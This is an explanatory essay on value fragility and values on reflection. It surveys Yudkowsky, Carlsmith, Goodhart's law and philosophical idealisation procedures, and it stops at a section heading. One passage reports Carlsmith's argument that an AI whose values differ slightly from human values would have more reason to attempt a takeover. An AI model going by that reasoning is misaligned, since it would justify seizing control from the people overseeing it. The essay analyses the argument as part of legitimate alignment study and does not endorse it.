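# How to define and test values on reflection and their fragility

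## The fragility claim and the ideas it uses

Value fragility is the claim that a future that a powerful agent strongly optimizes for one set of values will be poor by the standards of a slightly different set. It comes from writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where people use it to argue that a machine far more capable than humans would need almost exactly the right values. The claim applies equally to two people who agree about most things, if one of them decides what the whole future looks like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularized the idea in 2009, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated it more generally in 2024.

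### Yudkowsky's argument

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is whatever in an agent determines what it tries to bring about. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals. Yudkowsky thinks the inheritance must be detailed because a mind could share nearly all of human value and still produce a worthless future.

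His examples are minds of that kind, each with one piece missing. A mind without boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over, might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind without the idea that feelings should be about something real gives itself the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. Philosophers call a device that supplies such feelings an experience machine. In the last example, the mind lacks only the value of subjective experience, so it goes on making genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this example and says he doesn't know whether it is possible.

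His conclusion is a bit narrower than the title suggests. He says that more than one loss would, on its own, destroy all the value in the future, but he doesn't say that every loss would.

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind wouldn't notice that something had gone wrong, because wanting a thing as a means differs from wanting it for itself. Any agent has a practical reason to try out its options for a while, but once it has explored enough, it does best by sticking to the best option it has found. Humans also want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution that most possible minds wouldn't share. A mind without this desire has no motive to acquire it. Calling the lack a mistake requires a criterion of improvement, and he thinks the relevant criterion exists only in human brains.

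None of this requires the future to look human. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, and he expects something like it if things go well. If they go badly, he expects paperclips, a reference to his stock example of a mind with alien values. This is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. The essay mostly states its conclusion, and Yudkowsky says the full defence depends on 75% of his earlier posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

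Each of the examples deletes a whole component of value, which is an unusual kind of small error. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that these are rather specific ways of being "slightly different". But Yudkowsky has also made the broader claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI built from it would fall off rapidly. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, Yudkowsky (2013) formally named the idea the "fragility of value thesis". He wrote that getting a goal system 90% right doesn't secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly won't reach somebody who is 90% similar to him.

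The same MIRI post lists a "complexity of value thesis", according to which even an idealised version of human preferences takes a long description. Complexity is different from fragility, though people often confuse them. A novel is long but still readable with many misprints, while a phone number is short but useless with one wrong digit.

### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, restated the claim for any pair of agents. Suppose A and B have slightly different values on reflection, meaning the values each would endorse after some idealised process of thinking them over, and something steers the whole future as hard as it can towards A's values. Carlsmith claims that, by default, B should expect the result to be "quite low in value" by B's own standard.

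Yudkowsky contrasted human values with all others. In Carlsmith's version, A and B might be a person and a machine, or two people. If A's values differ slightly from B's, then presumably B's differ slightly from A's, so each should expect to be disappointed by the other's ideal future. Carlsmith also made the intensity of the optimisation part of the definition. He found Yudkowsky's essay unclear on whether the optimisation had to be extreme, but thought that most applications to AI assume it is. He left out of the definition the separate question of whether A and B would end up with different values if they started only slightly apart.

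### Value functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

The main theoretical argument for fragility relies on a few ideas from decision theory and economics, and the example of a garden can introduce most of them.

A value function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a gardener has 100 square metres to divide between flower beds and paths, and scores a layout by multiplying the two areas. Beds of 20 square metres and paths of 80 score 1,600. An even split scores 2,500, which is the maximum. Optimisation means finding or bringing about outcomes that score high. Searching every possible layout for the best one is much stronger optimisation than choosing the better of two sketches, even though the value function is the same.

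Now the gardener hires a contractor and tells him only to plant as large an area of flowers as he can. Flower area is a proxy because the contractor optimises it as his value function, while the gardener still judges the result by hers. As long as the beds cover less than half the plot, more flowers mean a higher score on both value functions, so a contractor with few plants will do a decent job. A contractor with unlimited plants will cover the whole plot, which follows his instructions perfectly but scores zero on the gardener's value function.

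Failures like this fall under Goodhart's law. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody uses it as a means of control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in distinguishing at least four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

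The contrast between regressional and extremal Goodhart matters most for fragility. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy and a goal correlate imperfectly, and the paper's example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidate is rarely the best player, but the team still does better than it would by drafting at random. In extremal Goodhart, the optimiser leaves the range in which the correlation existed. If the team could order a player of any height, it might end up with someone four metres tall who couldn't run. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

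Carlsmith thinks extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen. In his rough version, a true value function and a slightly wrong one correlate over a restricted set of ordinary options. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger set, and somewhere in it the correlation breaks down. From there on, learning that an outcome gets the highest possible score on the wrong function gives you no information about its true value, so your best estimate is the average true value of an outcome picked at random. Someone who would find a random arrangement of matter boring should therefore expect to find the optimised universe boring too.

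The general argument implies a result no better than chance, and the garden's result is worse than chance. A random layout would score about 1,667 on average, while the contractor's scores zero because flowers and paths compete for the same ground. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument's defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks. Later sections cover the formal work on that question.

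Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Carlsmith quotes, applies the same thought to human moralities. Most moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people built them to fit those cases. Alexander compares this to a stretch of railway near San Francisco where every line runs to the same stations, so it doesn't matter which train you board. Further on, the lines split, and some end on opposite sides of the map. He suggests that following utilitarianism far enough would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following a religious morality that far would mean having everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

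### Why the claim is about values on reflection

The fragility claim is about values on reflection because people's present values are often confused, and some of them conflict in ways that leave nothing definite to optimise. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays for each swap and ends up where she started. No holiday is best by her preferences, so it's unclear what it would mean to optimise hard for them. Other people in the essay are mistaken about facts. Alfred, for example, wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a simple robot with no feelings.

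An idealisation procedure is a process for turning such a muddle into something that can serve as a standard. It might give the person all the relevant information, have them imagine the consequences vividly, or remove inconsistencies. Alfred needs only one fact, because he stops worrying about the puppy's happiness once he learns what it is.

Reflective equilibrium is one state such a process might aim at. A person reaches it when their judgements about particular cases and their general principles fit together, after they have adjusted each to fit the other. Carlsmith's Giovanni has not reached it, because he holds three views that can't all be true. He thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If forced to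 choose, he would decide that there is a relevant difference, and his remaining views would then be consistent.

The idea appeared early in the AI literature, in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not get him what he wants. Fred may also have desires that he would disown. In a later example, he plans to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but he actually hates Steve. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky writes that any given human is "inconsistent under reflection". He expected some extrapolations of what people would want to be unpredictable or self-contradictory,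 and he wanted the AI to hold back in those cases.

The fragility claim relies on the same idea. The 2013 complexity thesis is about human preferences "after we take the limit of reflective equilibrium". Carlsmith later used the phrase "values-on-reflection" in asking which agents, human or otherwise, anyone should trust to optimise the universe hard. Considering values on reflection excludes disagreements that a little information would settle, such as when two people differ only because one of them is wrong about which box holds the diamond. Fragility is about the differences that remain once both have finished thinking. This depends heavily on what counts as finished, and Carlsmith has serious doubts about whether any one procedure for reflection deserves the authority to decide that.

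### What the claim supports

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in intellectual ability. Writers on AI risk often start from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a superintelligence could pursue more or less any goal. Carlsmith points out that this alone isn't much of a reason for alarm, since a gun can also point at any target and people still manage to aim it. The fragility claim adds a reason. If a superintelligence will optimise extremely hard, and if hard optimisation for slightly wrong values yields almost nothing of value, then only a tiny fraction of possible goals are acceptable. The builders would then have to identify values that give good results under extreme optimisation and make the machine pursue precisely those values, and a small error in either task would lose almost all of the future's value.

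People can worry about AI without believing any of this. They might think that a wide range of goals would turn out fine, but that current methods are too crude to give an AI even one of them.

Fragility also explains less than one might expect about why an AI would seize power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that would get 99% of what it wants from a world under human control. If taking over were easy enough, it might do so for the last 1%. Fragility matters more when a takeover is difficult and might fail, because it applies to the AI's values as well as to human ones. An AI whose values differed slightly from human values would expect a future optimised by humans to be nearly worthless by its own standard, so it would have more reason to risk a takeover.

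The same problem arises between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, two futures that Yudkowsky counts as worthless. If they would still think so on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers relative to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith doesn't accept that most people relate to each other this way, but he thinks that without further assumptions, the abstract argument leads towards trusting only oneself.

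The worry remains central to pessimism about AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds a similar concern at the core of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He agrees that the concern is serious for an AI that cares about long-run outcomes and optimises for them extremely hard, since even a minor flaw could then matter. But he replies that nobody needs to build an AI like that.

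Carlsmith's 2024 essay doesn't try to settle whether value fragility is true. He writes that many of the terms are "sufficiently imprecise that clean evaluation isn't yet possible", and he asks for more rigorous work on when to expect fragility and why. His definition doesn't specify how small a difference counts as slight, which process of reflection the agents go through, how strong the optimisation has to be, or how bad a future has to be to count as "quite low in value".

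## Splitting the claim into testable parts

The claim that human values are fragile under reflection could mean that two people who start with almost the same values would end up far apart after thinking them over. It could also mean that they would end up close together, but that the remaining gap would matter enormously once something optimised the whole future for one person's values. These claims need different evidence. A psychologist could study the first by asking people to reconsider their moral views, but this wouldn't show what happens when a powerful optimiser acts on the results.

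### Carlsmith's separate claims

In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith defines value fragility as a claim only about what happens after A and B have finished reflecting. The claim about reflection itself, which he calls "extremely non-convergent reflection", is that if A and B start with slightly different preferences, desires and ethical convictions, we should expect the values they would endorse on reflection to differ at least somewhat.

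Together, the two claims imply what he calls "real-world divergence", in which people who differ only slightly at first should expect to find little value in each other's ideal futures. Almost everyone differs slightly from everyone else, so this would apply to your friends and family. But either claim can be true without the other, as the table shows.

| | Strong optimisation for slightly different values gives very different futures | Strong optimisation for slightly different values gives futures that both sides like |
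|---|---|---|
| **Similar people end up with somewhat different values** | Real-world divergence: each person finds the other's ideal future nearly worthless | People still disagree after reflection, but each would be content with the other's ideal future |
| **Similar people end up with the same values** | Similar people can trust each other with the future, but can't trust a mind that ends up with slightly different values | Similar people want the same future, and would also be content with the ideal future of a mind slightly different from theirs |

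Carlsmith guesses that non-convergence is false for the most familiar ideas of reflection. He expects that slightly different versions of a single person would often arrive at the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards. He offers these as hunches and doesn't argue for them at length.

He also considers a version of the definition without reflection: for any two value systems that differ at least slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will be quite low in value according to the other. This covers an AI that optimises for paperclips but would have chosen staples if it had thought for longer. Its mistake makes no difference to the humans, who wanted neither. But this version also lets back in contradictory values, like Francene's holiday preferences, which leave nothing definite to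 optimise. It is also broader, because value systems that differ "at least slightly" include those with almost nothing in common.

Two further claims connect the theory to forecasts about AI. One is that sophisticated agents with enough time and resources will eventually optimise for something close to their values on reflection. Carlsmith's rough justification is that doing anything else would be a mistake by the agent's own standards, and sophisticated agents should avoid such mistakes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives a reason for doubt. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on something else. You might well buy the present anyway. If many people treat their reflective selves this way,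 then values on reflection are a poor guide to what people will do with the future, even if everyone's reflection would converge.

The other claim is that such agents will optimise with the extreme intensity that value fragility assumes. Carlsmith treats this as an open question, both for humans who control a superintelligence and for AIs acting on their own. If the claim is false, value fragility could be true in theory but have little bearing on the actual future.

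### Fragility as sensitivity

Even with the claims separated, "value is fragile" is still too vague to be true or false. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this point in a review of an essay by Katja Grace that questioned the fragility argument. He thought many of the people arguing about her essay were discussing different propositions without realizing it. He treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity. You take a starting state and some dynamics (the way events unfold from there), change the starting state a little, and see how much worse the final outcome gets by human standards. The answer depends on which change, or perturbation, and which dynamics you choose.

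For example, changing the goal of a machine that already maximises a fixed value function is a different perturbation from changing the training of a machine that is still learning what people value. The dynamics can vary too. A flawed copy of human values may do less damage in a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options, than in a machine that always takes the best one. Turner also counts the surrounding society as part of the dynamics. He suggests that if recommender systems had arrived in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well, people might have given up less of their attention and control, and flaws in the systems' training would have mattered less.

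The garden from the previous section shows the same thing with numbers. Write *u* for the gardener's value function, *x\** for the layout that is best by her standard, and *x′* for the layout the contractor chooses. Her loss is then

*u*(*x\**) − *u*(*x′*).

If he has unlimited plants, she loses all 2,500 points. If he has only enough for 40 square metres, he leaves 60 for paths, so her score is 40 × 60 = 2,400 and she loses 100, even though the error in his values is the same.

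This explains how two people can agree about human values, and about how far an AI's values are from them, and still disagree about fragility. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over quickly will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects a slow transition, with many partly aligned systems and incentives that keep things from going too wrong, will disagree. Turner would rather they asked which errors are dangerous under given dynamics, which dynamics can tolerate given errors, and what kind of systems humanity is likely to build. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that a suitable measure of distance could include much of the information about dynamics.

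### What a testable claim has to specify

Turner's two requirements and the gaps in Carlsmith's definition can be turned into a form. Anyone who claims that value is fragile, or that it isn't, should be able to answer these questions:

- Whose values does the claim compare?
- Which procedure, if any, turns their starting values into values on reflection?
- How do you measure the distance between two sets of values, and what distance counts as slight?
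- What does the optimising, and how much power does it have?
- Which outcomes could it bring about at all?
- Who judges the result?
- How large a loss counts?
- Is the claim about some cases, most cases or the worst case?

The question about the judge matters because the answer can depend on which agent is judging, even though Carlsmith's definition seems to apply equally in both directions. He gives the example of one agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist and another that wants as many as possible. The first would be perfectly satisfied with the second's universe, but the second would be badly disappointed by the first's, which might contain only one paperclip.

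The last question matters because people often support a claim about most cases with examples that show it only for some. If Yudkowsky is right about his example of a mind without boredom, at least one small change to human values is disastrous. Carlsmith's phrase "by default" suggests a claim closer to most changes being disastrous. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs to know about the worst change.

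Counterexamples have the same limitation. They can refute the claim that every pair of slightly different value systems is fragile, but they don't show whether most pairs are. Carlsmith points out that fragility can fail if A cares to some extent about how things go by B's standards, because A's optimisation then also promotes some of what B values. It also seems to fail if B mainly wants to prevent suffering, since B might accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, which would contain hardly any suffering.

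*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), for example, carefully defines a good future. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5, and a "near-best" one more than 0.9. The scale is based on gambles, so a future is worth exactly 0.5 if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

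Moorhouse and MacAskill then call a moral view "fussy" if it regards mostly-great futures as very unlikely, say below 1%. They assume that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. This definition fills in most of the form. The judge is a moral view, the feasible outcomes come from a well-informed probability distribution, the loss has a threshold, and the claim is about how often futures pass it.

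Fussiness differs from value fragility because it concerns futures that nobody has steered hard towards the best outcome. Suppose a moral view values flourishing equally in each of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill say humanity could affect. That view is fussy, since a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. But an optimiser that shared the view, except that it didn't care about one of the galaxies, would achieve almost everything the view asks for, as long as it did nothing terrible with that galaxy. To get from fussiness to fragility, you need a further argument that small errors in an optimiser's values would make it lose most of the achievable value.

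### How much reflection brings people together

Carlsmith's non-convergence claim is only about whether two agents end up with different values. It's more useful to know how much of their disagreement remains. A simple measure is the distance between their values after reflection divided by the distance before, which we can call the contraction ratio. If A and B start 0.10 apart and finish 0.05 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Reflection brought them closer if the ratio is below 1 and drove them apart if it is above 1. The ratio is zero only if they end up with exactly the same values.

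Carlsmith's definition of "extremely non-convergent" requires only that the final values be at least somewhat different, so any ratio above zero is enough, although the phrase suggests a ratio above 1. Two people who start 0.10 apart and finish 0.001 apart have resolved 99% of their disagreement, and they still fit his definition. His claim is therefore weaker than the claim that reflection drives people apart. It's also harder to refute, since evidence that people move closer together doesn't show that they would ever reach the same values.

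Forethought means the stronger kind of divergence. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The essay suggests that people may similarly agree on moral questions now because they have done very little reflecting so far. It describes reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views.

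If reflection works like a random walk, the ratio of final to initial distance can become very large. Suppose two people start one step apart and each takes 10,000 steps in random directions. They will typically end up about 141 steps apart (the square root of 20,000), so the ratio is about 141. This assumes that they move independently. If the same arguments moved both people in the same direction, they would stay about one step apart, and if good arguments pulled everyone towards the same view, the gap would shrink. We need evidence about real reflection to tell whether people would diverge.

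The ratio also depends on which differences you measure, and that choice can reverse the result. Forethought imagines two people who have both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Their moral principles have converged completely, but they may still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If you measure the difference between what each would fill the universe with, they could be further apart than when they started.

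### Why convergence may not be enough

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two stages combine. Let the best feasible future be worth 1 and extinction 0, as before, and suppose that each unit of distance between the optimiser's values and the judge's reduces the future's value to the judge by 10. A and B start 0.10 apart, and reflection with a ratio of 0.5 brings them to 0.05. If something then optimises the future for A's values, B still loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is half of the achievable value. Without reflection, B would have lost all of it.

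The opposite can happen too. Suppose reflection doubles the distance, from 0.10 to 0.20, but each unit of distance costs only 1 unit of value. B then loses 0.2 and keeps four fifths of the achievable value, although the two of them drifted apart. In this simple model,

loss = starting distance × contraction ratio × loss per unit of distance.

An experiment that measured only the contraction ratio would therefore leave the loss unknown. At the original loss rate of 10 per unit of distance, B would keep at least 90% of the value only if the ratio was 0.1 or lower. Longer reflection may help. If each round halved the remaining distance, four rounds would reduce it to 0.00625 and the loss to about 6%. The result would then depend heavily on when the agents stopped reflecting and started to optimise.

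The model makes the strong assumption that the loss is proportional to distance. But in Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone number, one wrong digit is as bad as five, which implies that bringing two sets of values closer together would achieve nothing until they matched exactly. The contraction ratio may also differ between pairs of people, so an average of 0.5 could include some pairs who moved apart.

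### Filling in the form

Carlsmith sums up the thought behind much AI pessimism as "if you get a superintelligence's values even slightly wrong, you're screwed". This leaves almost all of the questions on the form unanswered. Here is one way to fill in the rest, with thresholds chosen only for illustration.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Whose values? | Those of a person, and those of a superintelligence whose builders tried to copy them |
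| Which reflection procedure? | The person learns all the relevant facts and removes any contradictions. The machine keeps the values it had at the end of training |
| What distance counts as slight? | The two disagree about which outcome is better in at most 1% of pairs of everyday outcomes |
| Which optimiser, with how much power? | The machine brings about whichever feasible outcome its values rank highest, and nobody can stop it |
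| Which outcomes are feasible? | Anything physically possible with the matter and energy in the Solar System |
| Who judges? | The person, after reflection |
| What loss counts? | More than half of the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future |
| Some, most or the worst case? | At least 90% of the errors of this size that the training method would produce |

Someone could now argue against the claim without guessing what it means. It belongs with Carlsmith's revised version, because the machine never reflects. Other people might complete the sentence differently. If "screwed" meant extinction, for instance, an AI that keeps humanity alive in a mediocre future would count against the claim.

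If we change only the last answer, and claim just that the worst error of this size would lose more than half the value, the claim becomes easy to show. A machine could have the person's own values with one exception, an overwhelming desire for a Solar System full of paperclips. No everyday choice involves such a Solar System, so the machine and the person agree about every pair of everyday outcomes. The distance between them is therefore zero, but the machine still makes the paperclips. A measure based on the largest disagreement about any possible outcome would not count this error as slight. The example also does little to support the 90% version, because it doesn't show how often training would produce such an error.

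## Choosing what counts as reflection

Anyone testing a claim about values on reflection has to decide what counts as reflection. People could follow even a neutral-sounding instruction, such as "learn the facts and remove any contradictions", in many ways and end up with different values. The distance between A's and B's values on reflection would then depend on the procedure as well as on A and B. Philosophers have proposed several procedures, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person or what justifies a moral view.

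### Four kinds of procedure

The simplest option is to take people's desires as they are, so that whatever someone wants is good for them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the standard counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug only because they don't know its long-term effects. Full-information theories instead use what the person would want if they knew the facts. People often do change their minds this way. Loeb (1995) writes that his desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less. But Shemmer shows that these theories soon need more requirements. The person must also know about the alternatives, understand all this information, have experienced every life open to them, and choose sensible means to their ends.

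Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is closer to something people could do. The person calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, at times when they might affect a desire. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he considered a desire rational if it would survive this process. Rosati notes in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that Brandt required only available information. In a passage that the blogger Gwern quotes in *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb objected that this would make a person's good depend on the science of their day.

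A fully informed version of you might also be too different from you for their desires to matter much. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would be a good life for the labourer. In 1986, Peter Railton addressed this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser and asking what he would "want himself to want" when contemplating his actual situation. The mathematician can then recommend something other than mathematics.

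For David Lewis (1989), to value something is to want to want it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had fully imagined it. David Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires that we imagine perfectly accurately, but not that we have every true belief. Michael Smith (1994) proposed a related theory in which the adviser's desires must also form a coherent whole, and he expected all fully rational people to want the same things for the same circumstances. If he is right, the contraction ratio is zero for any two people who complete his procedure. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) says he thinks this convergence is unlikely. He would find it surprising if everyone who made something ugly had to be contradicting themselves, and he sees no more reason to expect a contradiction in every selfish act.

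Reflective equilibrium, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts with moral judgements instead of desires. Rawls wanted judgements that a person makes confidently and calmly, without a personal stake in the answer. When a judgement conflicts with a principle, the person revises whichever seems less secure. In 1979, Norman Daniels developed a wider version that also includes background theories, such as theories of what people are like or how societies work. Rawls left open whether a person could reach more than one equilibrium.

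Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts by extrapolating everyone's wishes. In the extrapolation, people would have "grown up farther together", so they would influence each other as they reflected. He intended this as a first procedure, which could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes were for a different one.

| Procedure | What goes in | What changes | When it stops | What comes out |
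|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information (Brandt) | One person's desires | The person takes in the relevant facts | When more exposure to the facts would change nothing | The desires that survive, and any new ones |
| Ideal adviser (Railton) | One person and their situation | The person's knowledge, imagination and reasoning | When the adviser knows everything relevant and makes no errors | What the adviser wants the actual person to want |
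| Reflective equilibrium (Rawls, Daniels) | Confident moral judgements, principles and, for Daniels, background theories | Any of these, wherever they conflict | When the person sees nothing left to adjust, though a new case can restart it | Judgements and principles that fit together |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | The wishes of all humanity | People's knowledge, thinking, character and shared history | No fixed point | Whatever the extrapolated wishes agree on |

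The choice of procedure can change the result even in simple cases. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't have it. Brandt's procedure might leave the desire in place, since she may already know all about the suffering. An adviser who shared her wish to be rid of it would tell her not to want it. Reflective equilibrium would ignore it unless she also judged that the co-worker deserved to suffer. Extrapolation would probably remove it, because Harriet would be more like the person she wishes she were. Depending on the procedure, reflection could close the gap between Harriet and a kinder colleague completely or leave it as wide as before.

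### The trouble with knowing everything

Rosati describes the ideal behind full information as a "birds-eye point of view" that includes every perspective you would have in the lives open to you. She and Sobel argue that no single person could occupy it.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how an adviser could compare all of your possible first kisses. After the first one, the adviser can no longer experience the others as first kisses. Amnesia between lives might solve that problem, but according to Gwern's outline of the argument, the adviser would then make separate judgements at different times, and something would have to weigh them if they disagreed. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

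Rosati's example is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, where trying one flavour doesn't change your tastes. You normally have to be a certain sort of person already to fully appreciate either life. Someone who could appreciate both might no longer have a settled personality on which to base a preference.

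Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her arguments don't affect theories that only require a person to know everything she is capable of knowing. Gwern suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never makes a mistake. Sobel notes that other philosophers avoid the comparison by rating each life separately, based on which of the person's desires in that life are satisfied and how strong those desires are. A tester would have to settle for limited information anyway, and would then need to decide which information to include.

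Rosati's other objection is that you might not care what your adviser wants. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted.

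We can't assume that the adviser wishes you well, either. Shemmer considers requiring benevolence, but this means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is supposed to define. He also imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion while becoming fully informed. The information allowed the conversion but didn't require it, and the adviser now wants you to convert too. Presumably another version of you could learn the same facts, stay an atheist, and advise you to stay one too. Full information gives you no way to choose between these two advisers.

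Carlsmith thinks an adviser with anything like full information would need a vast mind, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He compares it to happiness, admits it probably isn't conscious, and says he can't explain its appeal to the original Joe. When Joe leans towards a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe calls this a "mistake of truly ridiculous severity". Joe has no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe is a wiser version of himself or something as alien as a paperclip maximiser.

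### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch questioned whether people who think that desires create value have any reason to idealise those desires. He compared idealisation to looking after a watch. You keep the battery charged because you want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't make you wrong. Similarly, if your desires determine what is good for you, you can't justify improving them as a way of getting closer to the truth about it.

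Enoch thinks such theorists have a natural reason to go by actual desires. But actual desires give clearly wrong answers, as with the drug, and he considers it ad hoc to bring in idealised desires just to fix this. He concedes that his argument isn't a problem for someone who openly proposes to revise how people ordinarily think about value.

Sobel replied with the example of a test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These rules improve the test without anyone having to know the right answer beforehand. They give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and Sobel thinks idealisation should do the same for lives. If you want something only because you misunderstand what it would be like, in a sense you don't want that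 thing as it really is. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's view also gives a reason to reject some procedures, such as going by what people want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. These procedures seem arbitrary because they don't help to reveal what the person cares about, even though none of them is designed to favour a particular outcome.

His reply works best when better information would settle the matter. It doesn't help much with Giovanni, who already knows what buying the suit would be like and what would happen to the child. Giovanni needs to decide which of his conflicting moral views to give up, and he can't learn that from a more accurate forecast.

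### Who picks the procedure?

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with all of them. You could choose without consulting the person's attitudes, go by the attitudes they have now, or go by the attitudes they would have if idealised.

Full information is the most promising choice that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, since someone who has it can't learn anything more from the world. But they may still have conflicting values. In reflective equilibrium, for example, they need to decide how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases. Nick Beckstead suggested using whatever balance works in fields such as physics, where people can check the answers. Carlsmith asks why a standard that is good at finding truths should apply where there is no independent truth to find. Requiring empathy or a calm mood raises similar questions.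 Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" Any answer seems to need a value judgement, although the procedure was supposed to determine which value judgements to make.

Going by the person's present attitudes avoids imposing someone else's values, but people are often conflicted about procedures too. Carlsmith compares them to a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best one. A man might choose a different procedure depending on the weather, what he had for breakfast or which books he read first. It's also unclear why attitudes about procedures should have priority over other attitudes, since Harriet's wish to lose her sadistic desire is itself only a desire. And people could choose badly, for example by preferring a procedure that fixes their beliefs early and never exposes them to the facts. If we object that they wouldn't choose it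 if they were better informed, we are already appealing to their idealised attitudes rather than their present ones.

If we ask which procedure people would choose once idealised, we need to know which procedure would idealise them. Carlsmith considers accepting any procedure that people would endorse after going through it, but he thinks this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may well endorse the brainwashing, because they now believe it showed them what matters.

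The alternative is to stop checking at some point. Suppose your true values are whatever ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies spending a thousand years checking each step. It's unclear why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. A real person has to stop eventually for lack of time, but an ideal procedure is supposed to define the right answer, so any stopping point looks arbitrary if more thought could have changed the result.

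A more modest approach is to change in small steps and approve each one before taking it. Carlsmith finds this a reasonable way to decide whom to trust over your present self. But many small steps can still add up to a large change, and copies of the same person could approve every step and end up with different values.

### Insight or manipulation

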